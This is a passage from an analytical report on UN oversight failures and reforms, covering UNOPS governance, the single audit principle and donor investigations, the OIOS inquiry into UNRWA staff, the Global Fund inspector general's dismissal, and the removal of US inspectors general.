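The executive board shares some of the responsibility, because member states had told UNOPS how to use its surplus and did little when it used the money differently. They had less leverage than usual because UNOPS did not need their contributions. The board also supervises UNDP and the UN's population fund, so its members divide their time among three organizations. Clean audit opinions gave them little reason to spend more time on UNOPS.

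The board also seems to have known little about its own watchdogs. According to UNOPS, in 2022 the board asked the head of the internal audit and investigation group how freely that office could choose its subjects, spend its money and decide when to brief the board. The board was asking for these basic facts after the money had gone, and it was asking the office to assess its own independence. The head of audit knew best where the pressure came from, but might hesitate to describe it while still working for the executive director.

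At a special session, the United States and other wealthy donors demanded further investigation and recovery of the money, as Devex's *Donors demand accountability in UNOPS scandal* reported. UNOPS gave its internal auditors' work on the main partnerships to the UN's legal office, which leads the recovery effort. OIOS sent its own investigation report to the Secretary-General, and UNOPS said at the time that it had no access to it, so the agency was trying to repair its controls without the fullest account of how they had failed.

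Recovery has been slow. In its response to the auditors for the board's first session of 2026, UNOPS listed 34 recommendations it had not yet completed. It expected three of them, all about recovering money lost through S3i, to take until 2027.

In February 2023 the presidents of three executive boards (that of UNDP, the population fund and UNOPS; that of UNICEF; and that of UN-Women) asked the Joint Inspection Unit to examine how well the boards carried out their oversight, according to UNDP's *Information notes on management and independent offices views on JIU report* (2024). The organizations they supervise paid for the review with extra funds, according to the Joint Inspection Unit's annual report for 2023. The boards deserve credit for asking for the review, because governing bodies rarely invite criticism of their own work.

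The boards have been slower to act on the inspectors' recommendations. The inspectors wanted each board to set up a committee by the end of 2024 to assess them, according to UNDP (2024), but the boards later formed a joint working group instead. By August 2026, three and a half years after the boards had asked for advice, the group had got as far as a revised interim report with proposals on every recommendation (Joint Working Group, *Update on the Review of Governance and Oversight of the Executive Boards*, 2026). A joint answer takes longer because dozens of governments must agree on it, but it should also prevent the three boards from adopting different rules.

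### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Oil-for-Food | Central African Republic | UNOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few resources | Two to six auditors, though OIOS seldom asked for more | Investigators lacked resources for sexual violence cases, but this did not cause the Kompass inquiry | Little sign of it, and UNOPS had a large surplus |
| Reports that did not reach the governing body | The Security Council received no audit reports, and the Assembly received mild summaries | Officials kept the allegations inside the UN until the press reported them | Some doubts reached the board, but it had no clear picture of how freely auditors could brief it |
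| Overseers drawn into management's aims | Auditors took managers' advice on where to look and negotiated what to tell the Assembly | The head of OIOS discussed the case with the complainant and then opened it herself | Alleged by a critic but not confirmed |
| Boards that ignored warnings | Council members knew about the risk of kickbacks | Little evidence, since member states learned late | The board let UNOPS disregard its advice on the surplus |

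These cases give the least support to the most popular explanation for failed oversight, a shortage of resources. Oil-for-Food had far too few auditors, but a larger team with the same view of its remit would have written more reports on minor matters such as petty cash. UNOPS could easily have afforded more auditors. In the Central African Republic case, OIOS opened the case against Kompass too quickly, even though it had staff whose job was to assess the complaint first.

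The flow of information mattered more. In Iraq and the Central African Republic, someone inside the UN knew enough to raise the alarm, but officials above them softened the message or kept it from member states. A right to report directly to the governing body would have helped only if overseers used it. Nair could already report directly to the Assembly but told it little. Requiring overseers to report certain things, such as a refused audit or a critical recommendation that managers have ignored for a year, would make reporting depend less on one person's courage.

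UNOPS is the main case in which better reporting would not have been enough. Its board already knew enough to ask harder questions, but it needed members who would follow up. It is less clear whether better reporting would have been enough for the Security Council, since some members may have preferred to leave the Oil-for-Food kickbacks alone.

Press coverage preceded both the appointment of the Central African Republic panel and the change of leadership at UNOPS. Reporters had also described the Iraqi kickbacks three years before Annan appointed Volcker. Outside attention may make governments feel obliged to deal with a known problem. The pattern may also reflect the choice of cases, because scandals that stay out of the press rarely lead to public inquiries.

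It is hard to generalize from these three cases because inquiries follow disasters. The three inquiries would have taken place whether UN oversight fails in one programme out of five or one out of five hundred, and an audit that leads a manager to cancel a bad contract produces no inquiry. The investigators also worked backwards from a known loss, which makes every earlier warning look important. Auditors issue hundreds of warnings each year, and many must concern schemes that turn out fine.

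To estimate how often oversight works, someone would need to re-examine randomly chosen programmes in depth to see what the original auditors missed. The Joint Inspection Unit's 2026 check of a sample of old recommendations comes closest, but it tests only whether organizations followed the inspectors' advice, so it can't reveal a fraud that nobody noticed.

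## Why do donor states run their own investigations?

Cases like Oil-for-Food and UNOPS have given governments that pay for UN work reason to doubt that the UN's own overseers will catch future losses. Some of these governments check for themselves by asking for invoices, sending accountants to country offices and occasionally investigating UN staff. UN organizations resist many of these requests, and most cite the single audit principle, under which only a UN body's own appointed auditors may audit it.

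### What the single audit principle covers

The financial regulations of UN organizations make the external auditors "the sole judge" of whether to accept what management certifies about the accounts. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs goes much further. In its opinion, only oversight bodies with a mandate from the General Assembly may carry out any outside review, audit, inspection, monitoring, evaluation or investigation of UN activities. Its opinions bind the Secretariat and the UN's funds and programmes, and other agencies generally rely on them.

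The most obvious reason for the rule is cost. If ten governments pay for a vaccination campaign and each sends accountants, the same clerks must find the same invoices ten times. Two teams may also reach different verdicts on the same accounts. Miranda Hita (2025), in *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*, adds that donors pay their own agents but do not always pay for the time the organization's staff spend on these checks. Other contributors may then cover the difference.

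The rule also protects equality between member states. All of them supervise the organization through its governing body, but few can afford their own investigators. A government that inspects alone can press managers for changes without the other members seeing the request or voting on it.

UN organizations also cite their immunity, which covers their archives, and their independence. The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence staff.

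Miranda Hita, an inspector at the Joint Inspection Unit, accepts the argument from independence but thinks that organizations take the other two legal arguments too far. In his view, the auditors' monopoly covers only the financial statements, and he finds no equivalent rule for evaluations or investigations. The lawyers' broad reading would also rule out the assessments of whole organizations that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the climate funds already carry out with the organizations' consent. The inviolability of archives prevents forced entry but does not stop an organization from opening its files voluntarily. The unit presented both readings of the principle to the auditors in November 2025 (*Presentation to the 2025 Regular Session of the Panel of External Auditors*, 2025).

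In Miranda Hita's view, an organization that refuses a donor's request has usually chosen to do so, and the donor can ask why. He advises organizations to base a refusal on their independence, which they cannot lawfully give up.

The dispute arises partly because "single audit" has two meanings. Under a 1996 US law, a single audit covers the recipient's accounts and its federal grants, including whether it complied with their terms. US agencies must then rely on that audit as far as it meets their needs. An American official who hears that the UN has had its single audit may reasonably ask where it covers US funding.

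### Why ordinary audits leave donors unsatisfied

The UN's auditing arrangements suit an organization funded mainly by dues. But in 2023 dues provided only a fifth of the UN system's $67.6 billion in revenue, and about 60% came from earmarked contributions, which donors give for a particular project, country or theme. UNICEF, UNDP and the World Food Programme received no dues.

The donors that make the most requests are largely those that earmark the most money. In 2023 the United States gave $13.0 billion and earmarked $9.1 billion of it, while China gave $2.3 billion, 93% of it as dues. Organizations told Miranda Hita that the United States made all seven types of request in his classification and that China made four.

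An external auditor's sample may not include any payments from a particular donor's project. Internal auditors plan their work around risks to the organization and rarely audit an individual grant. Eleven of the 28 organizations do not publish their internal audit reports, although eight of those publish summaries.

Several major donors also told Miranda Hita that they had limited faith in some internal oversight offices, which they considered underfunded, unresponsive and not fully independent. He noted that many of these donors sit on the governing bodies that approve oversight charters and budgets. But a donor has only one vote among dozens on those bodies, while it can set its own conditions in a funding agreement.

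### The inspectors' review of October 2025

Miranda Hita sent questionnaires to all 28 organizations that take part in the Joint Inspection Unit and received 30 replies, because two offices of the Secretariat answered separately. Only seven of the 24 governments he wrote to replied, and none of the eight development banks, funds and foundations did, though he interviewed officials from the United States, Britain, the EU and three international funds. Many organizations also withheld their donor agreements from him. His figures therefore mostly reflect the recipients' view of the problem.

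| Type of request | Example | Organizations that receive it, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the whole organization | Testing its rules against the donor's standards before giving money | 24 |
| Audit | Invoices for a sample of payments | 23 |
| Investigation | News of an allegation before an inquiry opens | 20 |
| Evaluation | A separate study of a project's results | 18 |
| Risk | The organization's internal list of risks | 18 |
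| Programme monitoring | Site visits by the donor's contractors | 18 |
| Financial reporting | Accounts in the donor's own format or currency | 18 |

Almost 60% of the organizations said they lacked the capacity to deal with these requests. Miranda Hita also reports that over half of the largest organizations described the burden as high, but that group has only four members, and its percentages (54% high, 43% medium and 4% low) look like shares of 28 answers about seven types of request. Few organizations could say what the requests cost them.

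His most useful finding is that executive heads can usually accept earmarked money without asking the governing body, and that no organization seemed to have a system for telling the governing body which oversight conditions came with the money. In 2021 the Board of Auditors sampled 89 grant agreements and found that 17 contained provisions that did not fully comply with UN rules. Managers who compete for funds have an incentive to sign agreements first and dispute the conditions later, so donors can obtain conditions from managers that other member states might have refused.

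Miranda Hita made seven formal recommendations, six to executive heads and one to governing bodies. Executive heads should report the main donor conditions to their governing bodies, explain in each agreement what assurance the donor will get, and have lawyers check unusual clauses. They should also publish their rules and oversight reports in one easily found place, seek approval before waiving any of the cost of a donor's checks, and define what investigators may disclose. Governing bodies should ask donors to respect the organizations' independence.

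One informal suggestion is that internal auditors take on donors' requests when the donor pays the full cost. UNDP already does something like this, and some World Bank agreements let the organization's own auditors do the work. Paying for an audit would solve the problem of coverage, but a donor that thinks the auditors are afraid of the executive head will still want its own audit.

The unit gave organizations similar advice in 2017, when it made 13 recommendations on donor reporting and assessments. Most organizations said they had carried them out, but Miranda Hita found only two recommendations that most had actually carried out.

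He was much stricter about investigations than about audits. Some donors want progress reports on open cases, some want to join the investigation, and some agreements let the donor freeze its money as soon as it hears of an allegation. He thought organizations should normally give donors only anonymous, general or statistical information, because details could expose witnesses or prejudice the accused, but he allowed for the UN's duty under the 1946 convention to cooperate with national authorities. When a donor's investigators are also law-enforcement officers, the donor and the organization can easily disagree about which rule applies.

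### The 19 UNRWA staff

The sharpest dispute of this kind concerns UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In January 2024 Israel gave Philippe Lazzarini, then UNRWA's commissioner-general, a list of 12 employees it suspected of taking part in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. UNRWA dismissed the people on the list before any investigation, and OIOS then opened one. After more allegations in March and April, OIOS was investigating 19 people.

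OIOS finished its investigation in August 2024. The table combines the United Nations' *Note to correspondents* (2024) with Lazzarini's statement of the same day, which the United Nations (2024) also published.

| Staff | What OIOS found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence to support the allegation | The person returned to work |
| 9 | Insufficient evidence of involvement | OIOS closed the cases |
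| 9 | Evidence that they may have been involved, if someone could authenticate and corroborate it | Lazzarini ended their employment |

OIOS found too little evidence or none against ten people and stronger evidence against nine, so at least three of the 12 people on Israel's original list must have been among the ten.

OIOS saw only copies of the Israeli evidence, and the originals stayed in Israeli custody. It could not independently authenticate the information, according to UN News' *Nine UNRWA staff to be fired for potential role*. An investigator can compare a copy with other records, but forensic tests usually need the original paper or device, and someone has to explain where it came from.

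Evidence that "could indicate" possible involvement falls well short of the clear and convincing evidence the UN needs to dismiss someone for misconduct. Lazzarini nevertheless decided that the nine could not work for UNRWA. An aid agency can hardly keep employing someone under such a suspicion, but no one had proved or disproved the accusation when the nine left.

### The American critique

The United States was long one of UNRWA's main donors. The inspector general's office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID OIG) is a law-enforcement body, legally independent of the agency it oversees. It continued to investigate after the State Department absorbed USAID in 2025. It asked OIOS for the full UNRWA report, but in October 2024 OIOS gave it only a redacted version.

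OIOS provided the full text about a year later. Kaplan and Bottary (2025), who both held acting posts at USAID OIG, then set out what they considered the office's faults in a memo to an American ambassador at the UN, *Identified Deficiencies in the United Nations (UN) Office of Internal Oversight Services*, dated 15 December. The memo became public only in September 2026, when Senator Chuck Grassley authorized its release.

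Kaplan and Bottary thought it unreasonable to expect independent authentication of material captured from Hamas. They noted that OIOS had offered no evidence of forgery and said their office had found no reason to doubt the material. This weakens any suggestion that the evidence was fake but does not authenticate it, and they did not explain how their office had tested it. OIOS might have gone further by asking to examine the originals in Israel or to interview the people who collected them, but it is unclear from the memo whether it tried.

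Their criticism of the scope is stronger. OIOS asked whether the 19 had taken part in the attack and drew no conclusions about whether they belonged to Hamas's military wing. In June 2024, during the investigation, UNRWA explicitly banned staff from belonging to any armed group. Applying the new ban to someone who had already left such a group would have been unfair, but OIOS could have asked about current membership. With such a narrow inquiry, a fighter who stayed at home on 7 October could avoid an adverse finding.

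They also complained that OIOS reported finding nothing of interest in the staff members' email archives but did not explain how it had searched them. OIOS should have reported its search method. But people planning an attack are unlikely to have used their work email, so a better search might also have found nothing.

The last complaint was that UNRWA had dismissed the people on the January list without a finding of misconduct, saying it did so to protect its ability to deliver aid. Kaplan and Bottary warned that these people could then find jobs with other aid organizations that receive American money. USAID OIG had opened an investigation called Operation Stop the Carousel in November 2025 to prevent this.

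The memo's description of the referrals is also weak. Kaplan and Bottary wrote that their office had referred 17 people "believed to have supported and/or participated in" the attack to the State Department. Twelve days earlier, USAID OIG (2025) had described the same group more broadly, as people believed to be affiliated with Hamas or to have supported or taken part in the attack. According to Jewish Insider's *USAID inspector general’s office investigating U.N. staff for Hamas ties*, the office had connected three of them to the attack and the other 14 to Hamas.

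By June 2026 USAID's inspector general had referred 101 current or former UNRWA staff, including teachers and school principals, according to USAID OIG's *USAID Inspector General’s Continuing Investigation Leads to Referral*. A referral asks the State Department to consider barring someone from American-funded work and is not a finding of guilt. On 12 June UNRWA dismissed 70 people, citing the safety of its operations in Gaza. It said the dismissals did not validate the claims and that Israel had not answered its repeated requests for evidence, according to JNS's *UNRWA fires 70 staffers after U.S. watchdog probe into alleged terror ties*.

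### Six months to two years for an answer

In March 2026 Kaplan told a congressional hearing that his office had waited six months to two years for five UN agencies to reply to requests for information on ten investigations. He said the UN used "every excuse in the book", according to JNS's *UN uses ‘every excuse in the book’ to obstruct probes*. He wanted the State Department to make access to information a condition of every grant to the UN. He also objected that USAID had required aid groups in dangerous areas to submit staff names for American vetting but had exempted UN staff.

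The UN denies withholding information. In December 2025 the Secretary-General's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said it was sharing information with the US government. William Deere, who ran UNRWA's Washington office, told Fox News that the UN had handed over the unredacted report months earlier and that it was "simply disingenuous" to suggest otherwise. The two accounts of the report are consistent, because OIOS first refused to share it and later agreed. But USAID OIG mentioned only the refusal, both in its statement of 3 December 2025 and in its oversight plan of May 2026.

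USAID OIG told Congress that UNDP had not answered its requests and that the UN's migration agency had answered only in part. UNDP said it had never received an inquiry, and the migration agency said it had replied fully and promptly, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *UN Agencies Are Stonewalling a Probe Into Their Employees' Ties to Hamas*. The Beacon is a conservative outlet that campaigns against UNRWA, but it printed the agencies' denials. A dated log of requests and replies would settle most of the dispute.

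The best-documented delay in sharing information occurred when USAID OIG was investigating the theft of food aid in Ethiopia. It already had an information-sharing agreement with the World Food Programme's inspector general. But according to USAID OIG (2026), its request waited for more than a year because the programme's managers and its inspector general gave conflicting accounts of who could release the information. Any donor could have had the same problem, and one sentence in the agreement naming who decides might have prevented it.

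### Independence, evidence or trust

There is little evidence that OIOS bent its findings to protect the UN. An unnamed Western diplomat called the UNRWA investigation "a complete cover-up" in the Washington Free Beacon but offered no proof. OIOS reported possibly incriminating evidence against nine UN employees, which it would not have done in a cover-up. The investigation's narrow scope is more worrying, because an office can avoid trouble by answering only the question it was given. Outsiders cannot tell whether OIOS kept the scope narrow for that reason or was just following the allegations it had received.

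Differences in evidence explain more of the disagreement. USAID OIG had intelligence sources and diplomatic channels that OIOS lacked. It also investigated a wider question and applied a lower standard of proof, since American officials can bar someone from federal funds if they more likely than not committed misconduct. Both offices could therefore investigate honestly and still reach different conclusions about the same employee.

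Distrust made the lack of evidence harder to fix. USAID OIG called the redacted report useless for its purposes, yet it thought OIOS should accept copies of evidence while Israel kept the originals. Each side wanted the other to rely on material that the other could not examine. Miranda Hita found that few funding agreements oblige donors to tell the UN when they suspect misconduct, and he wanted all of them to. Such a clause would give UNRWA a claim to the information behind the American referrals, although the United States would probably hold back anything that revealed its sources.

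### Serving states that are at war

OIOS works for all member states, including Israel and states that have sided against it, and depends on the parties for much of its evidence. It cannot compel an army to hand over a captured phone or an armed group to produce a witness. But it could ask to examine original evidence where it is held, with a forensic expert from a country both sides accept. If a state refused, OIOS could publish the refusal and specify which findings rested on that state's material, so that readers could distinguish accusations that failed a test from those that nobody had been able to test.

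OIOS could also publish a summary of its methods, its standard of proof and the questions it left out. In the UNRWA case, the public learned little beyond three numbers and a few cautious phrases, so critics and defenders gave their own versions. The Jerusalem Post's *US inspector general criticizes UN probe of UNRWA staff* stated that OIOS had found sufficient evidence to substantiate the allegations against nine people, which is more than OIOS concluded.

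UNRWA, as the employer, had to decide separately what to do with the accused staff. It could suspend them while OIOS investigated, and dismiss them for misconduct only if the evidence met the UN's standard. Suspension would have kept them out of schools and clinics without UNRWA having to either fire people on unproven claims or return possible attackers to work. But long suspensions are expensive, and in a war investigators may never get the evidence they need.

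Sharing names is the hardest part. Any member state can request OIOS's confidential investigation reports, so in principle Israel's allies and enemies have the same right to ask. A person named in a report may live within reach of an army or armed group that wants to kill them. Miranda Hita warns that disclosing details of partners or beneficiaries can endanger civilians. OIOS could give every requesting state the same redacted text and release names only to investigators who accept written limits on their use and agree to share their own evidence in return. But it could do little to enforce those limits once a government's intelligence service had the names.

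## Does an inspector general who answers to a board do better?

Several large donors told a UN inspector that they did not consider some internal oversight offices fully independent. An organization could address that complaint by having the office report to the governing body instead of the executive head. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, has done this since 2005. In the US government, inspectors general report both to the head of their agency and to Congress. In both systems, inspectors general have published findings that embarrassed the people in charge, and judges have found that superiors broke the rules when they dismissed inspectors general.

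### How the Global Fund's office works

The Global Fund is not part of the UN. Its board includes donor and recipient governments, foundations, companies and charities. The Fund makes grants to health ministries and other organizations, which often pass some of the money on, so much of the opportunity for theft lies outside its Geneva headquarters.

The Global Fund's board created the inspector general's office in 2005 and decided to appoint the inspector general itself, on a committee's recommendation. The office's staff grew from 27 in 2012 to 47 by early 2017, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2017), a group that campaigns for the Fund.

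The Global Fund's *Charter of the Office of the Inspector General* (2022) lets the office examine the books of anyone who receives the Fund's money, including suppliers, and inspect them unannounced. The inspector general alone decides whether to open or close an investigation. The office reports the facts and either agrees on corrective action with managers or makes recommendations, but like OIOS, it cannot punish anyone.

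The executive director provides administrative support but has no say over the office's plans or money. The board approves the office's priorities and budget, and has promised enough money for its work plan. The inspector general's final audit and investigation reports go on the Fund's website under a disclosure policy that the board approves, whereas OIOS keeps its investigation reports confidential.

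The charter gives the office weaker powers at the Fund's own headquarters. Investigators who want to read staff emails or personnel files must make a specific request, and the Fund's Legal Counsel decides which material is relevant. This protects privacy, but it also means that a lawyer who presumably advises management controls what investigators see. The list of people and bodies that the office can investigate for fraud includes grant recipients and their suppliers and agents, but does not name the Fund's own managers. Some complaints about managers may belong to the board's ethics committee, which must pass on anything that falls to the inspector general. The office can clearly audit the executive director's decisions, but it may at first be unclear who should handle an accusation that the executive director took a bribe.

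The office must also go through the board's audit and finance committee, which approves the office's yearly work plan. On matters the board has delegated to this committee, the inspector general must try to reach agreement with it before approaching the full board. A small committee can follow the work more closely than a large board, but this arrangement also gives its members a lot of influence.

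### The cost of publishing bad news

In 2011 the Associated Press reported that the office of John Parsons, then the inspector general, had uncovered millions of dollars in losses in the Fund's grants. Germany and the European Commission were among the donors that temporarily withheld money, according to the Associated Press' *Multibillion-dollar health fund fires watchdog* (2012). The Fund made no new grants until 2014, and its executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, resigned in January 2012. PMLive, a pharmaceutical news site, attributes both to the shortfall that followed the findings, but the budget cuts many governments were making at the time probably contributed too.

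The Fund had about $23 billion, so losses of $50 million would have been about 0.2% of its money. Auditors examine only some grants, so the true losses were presumably higher than the losses they found. But donors had no comparable figures for organizations that kept their audits private, as some UN bodies still do. Donors who react only to published losses therefore punish the organizations that look for and disclose them.

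### The dismissal of John Parsons

On 15 November 2012 the board dismissed Parsons, saying his performance was unsatisfactory and citing a performance review, an outside peer review of the audit function and a report by its audit and ethics committee. Press reports at the time said that some board members thought he was too outspoken about relatively small amounts of corruption.

Parsons's supporters thought the board was punishing him for doing his job well. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *AHF Blasts Global Fund for “Hatchet Job” In Firing Inspector General* (2012) described a board that did not welcome scrutiny. In the *January February 2016 Tips and Information Newsletter* (2016) of FICSA, the federation of international civil servants' associations, Parsons's lawyer said the real reason for the dismissal was his refusal to give in to interference from the committee. According to the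 Government Accountability Project, a committee member said that the chair had pressed members to support the dismissal, and that he himself was forced out after refusing.

These accounts come from the inspector general, his lawyer and groups that took his side, while the board's account comes from the people who dismissed him. The peer review is the most useful evidence for the board, because outsiders carried it out. But a review can find real weaknesses in an office and still serve as a pretext for removing its head.

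Parsons appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from the Fund. In February 2016 the tribunal set the dismissal aside as procedurally unfair, according to Lloyd, in *ILO Administrative Tribunal Upholds Appeal by Former Inspector General John Parsons*. It accepted that the board could dismiss an inspector general for poor performance, but found that the board had not properly warned Parsons that his job was at risk or given him an adequate chance to improve.

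The tribunal also found that the committee had no authority to advise the board on Parsons's performance, and that its chair had exceeded his powers by managing the assessment. The board had thus given up its own duty to judge Parsons. The case exposed a gap in the design, because the board had the right to assess the inspector general but depended for information on the committee, which knew his work best.

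The Fund had to pay Parsons the salary and benefits he would have earned until his planned retirement in June 2016, minus other earnings. It also had to pay him 150,000 Swiss francs in moral damages and remove the news release about his performance from its website. The tribunal called the release a serious affront to his reputation but rejected his claim that the Fund had defamed him maliciously.

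The ruling came more than three years after the dismissal. It awarded Parsons money but did not reinstate him, and the Fund paid, not the board members who had dismissed him. Such a ruling might not deter a board that badly wanted to remove an inspector general.

### What happened to the office afterwards

The office survived the dismissal. The board replaced Parsons with Martin O'Malley, formerly chief auditor of a South African banking group, and the staff grew by about three-quarters over the next four years. A later inspector general, Mouhamadou Diagne, served for more than five years and left to become the World Bank's vice-president for integrity. In March 2013, while the post had no permanent holder, the board narrowed the office's remit slightly by specifying that it would not evaluate the impact of programmes, according to Garmaise, in *Revised Charter Clarifies That the OIG’s Role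 Does Not Include Evaluating Programme*. This was defensible, since the Fund has a separate group of experts for evaluation.

Under the current charter, the inspector general must confirm the office's independence to the board at least once a year and disclose any interference. This report goes to the board through the audit and finance committee, so if the committee's chair were the one interfering, as Parsons alleged, the chair would be among the first to read the complaint. The inspector general could still approach the full board, but sending this report to every board member at the same time would be simpler.

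### Inspectors general in the US government

Congress wrote the Inspector General Act of 1978 to remove the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. The act began with 12 inspectors general, and by July 2026 the federal government had 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints those in Cabinet departments and large agencies, with the Senate's consent. The heads of smaller agencies generally appoint their own, which puts those inspectors general in a position closer to that of a typical UN oversight chief.

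| | Global Fund | US Cabinet departments |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the inspector general | The board | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who can dismiss the inspector general | The board | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| Who approves the budget | The board, within the Fund's operating budget | Congress, in a separate account |
| Who receives the reports | The board, through a committee, with a copy to the executive director | The department's head and Congress |
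| Powers to obtain evidence | Access to records of the Fund and its recipients | Access to department records, subpoenas and sworn interviews |

An inspector general reports to both the agency head and Congress, under fixed deadlines. Twice a year the inspector general gives a report to the agency head, who has 30 days to send it to Congress and can add comments but cannot change the text. For a particularly serious problem, the inspector general writes to the head at once, and the head must pass the letter to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general must also put audits on their websites within three days of submitting them to the agency. These rules make it hard for an agency head to suppress a critical report, though a cautious inspector general could still write a bland one.

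Inspectors general also check one another. Their coordinating council, CIGIE, arranges peer reviews, recommends candidates for vacant posts and has a committee that handles allegations against inspectors general and their senior staff. This is a better way to oversee them than the arrangement at OIOS, whose investigations division has handled complaints about its own colleagues.

The protection against dismissal is weaker. A president has never needed to prove misconduct. In 2008 Congress required advance notice of a removal, and it strengthened the rule in 2022, after President Donald Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2020 with little explanation. The president now has to give Congress substantive reasons specific to the case. Legislators have a month to object, but they cannot veto the decision.

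### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. They included the inspectors general of all but two Cabinet departments. Congress got no advance notice, and the agencies cut off the officials' access to computers and buildings.

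In February the president also dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), just after Martin's office published a report on the risks of dismantling the agency. Later that year, the office's acting leaders criticized OIOS's UNRWA investigation.

*Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by the campaign group American Oversight, points out that some of the inspectors general dismissed in January had been looking into companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close adviser to Trump. But the White House removed the inspectors general of nearly all the Cabinet departments at once, so this is a weak explanation for the January dismissals as a whole. The timing of Martin's dismissal is more suspicious because it followed a particular report.

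Eight of the former inspectors general sued. Another of those dismissed, Eric Soskin of the Department of Transportation, filed a brief supporting the government. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly violated the act but refused to reinstate anyone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She reasoned that he could lawfully remove the plaintiffs again after 30 days' notice, and that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm. The ruling shows that a notice rule gives officials little protection from a superior who is willing to break it.

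Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. This is a serious argument for elected governments, but it gives little support to an executive head chosen by diplomats. The Court did not address every other rule that protects an agency's independence, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), so it is uncertain whether the notice requirement would survive.

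In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The plaintiffs had also asked for back pay, which they are now more likely to get than reinstatement.

### Vacancies, staff and successors

The offices survived but shrank. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that in 2026 the average Cabinet department's inspector general had over 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, and that these offices were issuing fewer audits and investigations. Much of the federal government was also losing staff, so these figures alone do not show an attack on oversight. The group's *Weakening the watchdogs* adds that Congress had not let average funding for the offices fall since the 2024 fiscal year. Congress could therefore protect the offices' funding but not stop experienced staff from leaving. Similarly, the UN General Assembly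 approved investigators for OIOS, but the Secretariat's hiring restrictions kept the office from recruiting them.

Some inspector general posts have gone a long time without a permanent appointee. On 17 September 2026, the GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* found that the Department of Education had exceeded the legal time limit for its vacant inspector general post. The GAO reported the same violation at the Department of Commerce that day.

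The White House budget office also cut off funding in 2025 for the council that the inspectors general share, and the council's acting chair warned Congress that closing it would end shared services built up over 17 years, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. Fifteen former inspectors general later opposed a bill that would abolish the council and move control into the president's office, according to POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*.

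US law requires presidents to choose inspectors general for their integrity and ability, without regard to party. In the week before 4 December 2026, three Senate committees considered nominees for six posts, including those at the State Department and NASA, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). One nominee had helped write a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which gives Republicans a reason to hurry. A nominee with a political past may still become a fair inspector general, but employees will not know that when deciding whether to report a colleague.

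### Research on who controls oversight

*The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations* (2010), by the political scientist Alexandru Grigorescu, examines why oversight offices became common. Explaining why organizations adopt such offices does not show that the offices work, since a government can support a new office mainly to quiet its critics.

*The Politics of Evaluation in International Organizations* (2023), by Vytautas Jankauskas and Steffen Eckhard, addresses control more directly. They studied 21 organizations in the UN system, conducted about 120 interviews with evaluators, diplomats and officials, and analysed the text of more than 200 evaluation reports. They found that political interests affected who controlled evaluation units, how organizations designed them and what the reports contained. They recommend that organizations acknowledge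 those interests and design the units accordingly, rather than isolate evaluators from everyone with an interest in the results.

This research concerns evaluators, who judge programmes and whose findings seldom end anyone's career, so investigators may face greater pressure. It still gives good reason to doubt that a governing body would be neutral if oversight offices reported to it, because member states also want some programmes to look successful.

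### What a board gains, and what it can do

Answering to a board removes an inspector general's most direct conflict of interest, which is reporting to the executive they oversee. At the Global Fund, the executive director could not block publication of the inspector general's findings, and resigned ten months before the board dismissed the inspector general. Few heads of oversight in the UN system could expect to stay in office longer than an executive head they had embarrassed.

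An inspector general who answers to a board depends on it, and the board has its own reasons to dislike bad news. Board members at the Fund have to persuade parliaments to keep paying, and some represent countries whose ministries the office audits. They can dismiss an inspector general with no higher authority to stop them, and a tribunal can only review the decision later. The US system has a similar weakness, because a president can remove nearly all the Cabinet departments' inspectors general in one evening, and Congress has only a right to be notified.

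Requiring two bodies to agree would make dismissal harder. The UN already requires the General Assembly's approval to dismiss the head of OIOS. The Global Fund could keep its board in charge of appointments and budgets but let a dismissal take effect only after an outside panel had heard the inspector general and confirmed the grounds. An incompetent inspector general would then stay a few extra months, probably on leave, but that would cost less than three years of litigation. The board would also have to prove its case while the inspector general could still return to work.

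## How are agencies that hold secret information audited?

The Global Fund's inspector general can publish reports online because a grant for mosquito nets involves few secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have less freedom to publish. IAEA inspectors check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. OPCW inspectors check that governments have destroyed their chemical weapons and that factories are not making new ones. Between them, they see reactor designs, trade secrets and military sites, and governments let them in on condition that they keep what they see confidential.

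Secrecy makes oversight harder. An auditor needs the file to judge an inspection, but each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. Member states, journalists and other outsiders cannot check the auditor's conclusion against the evidence.

### Internal oversight and external audit

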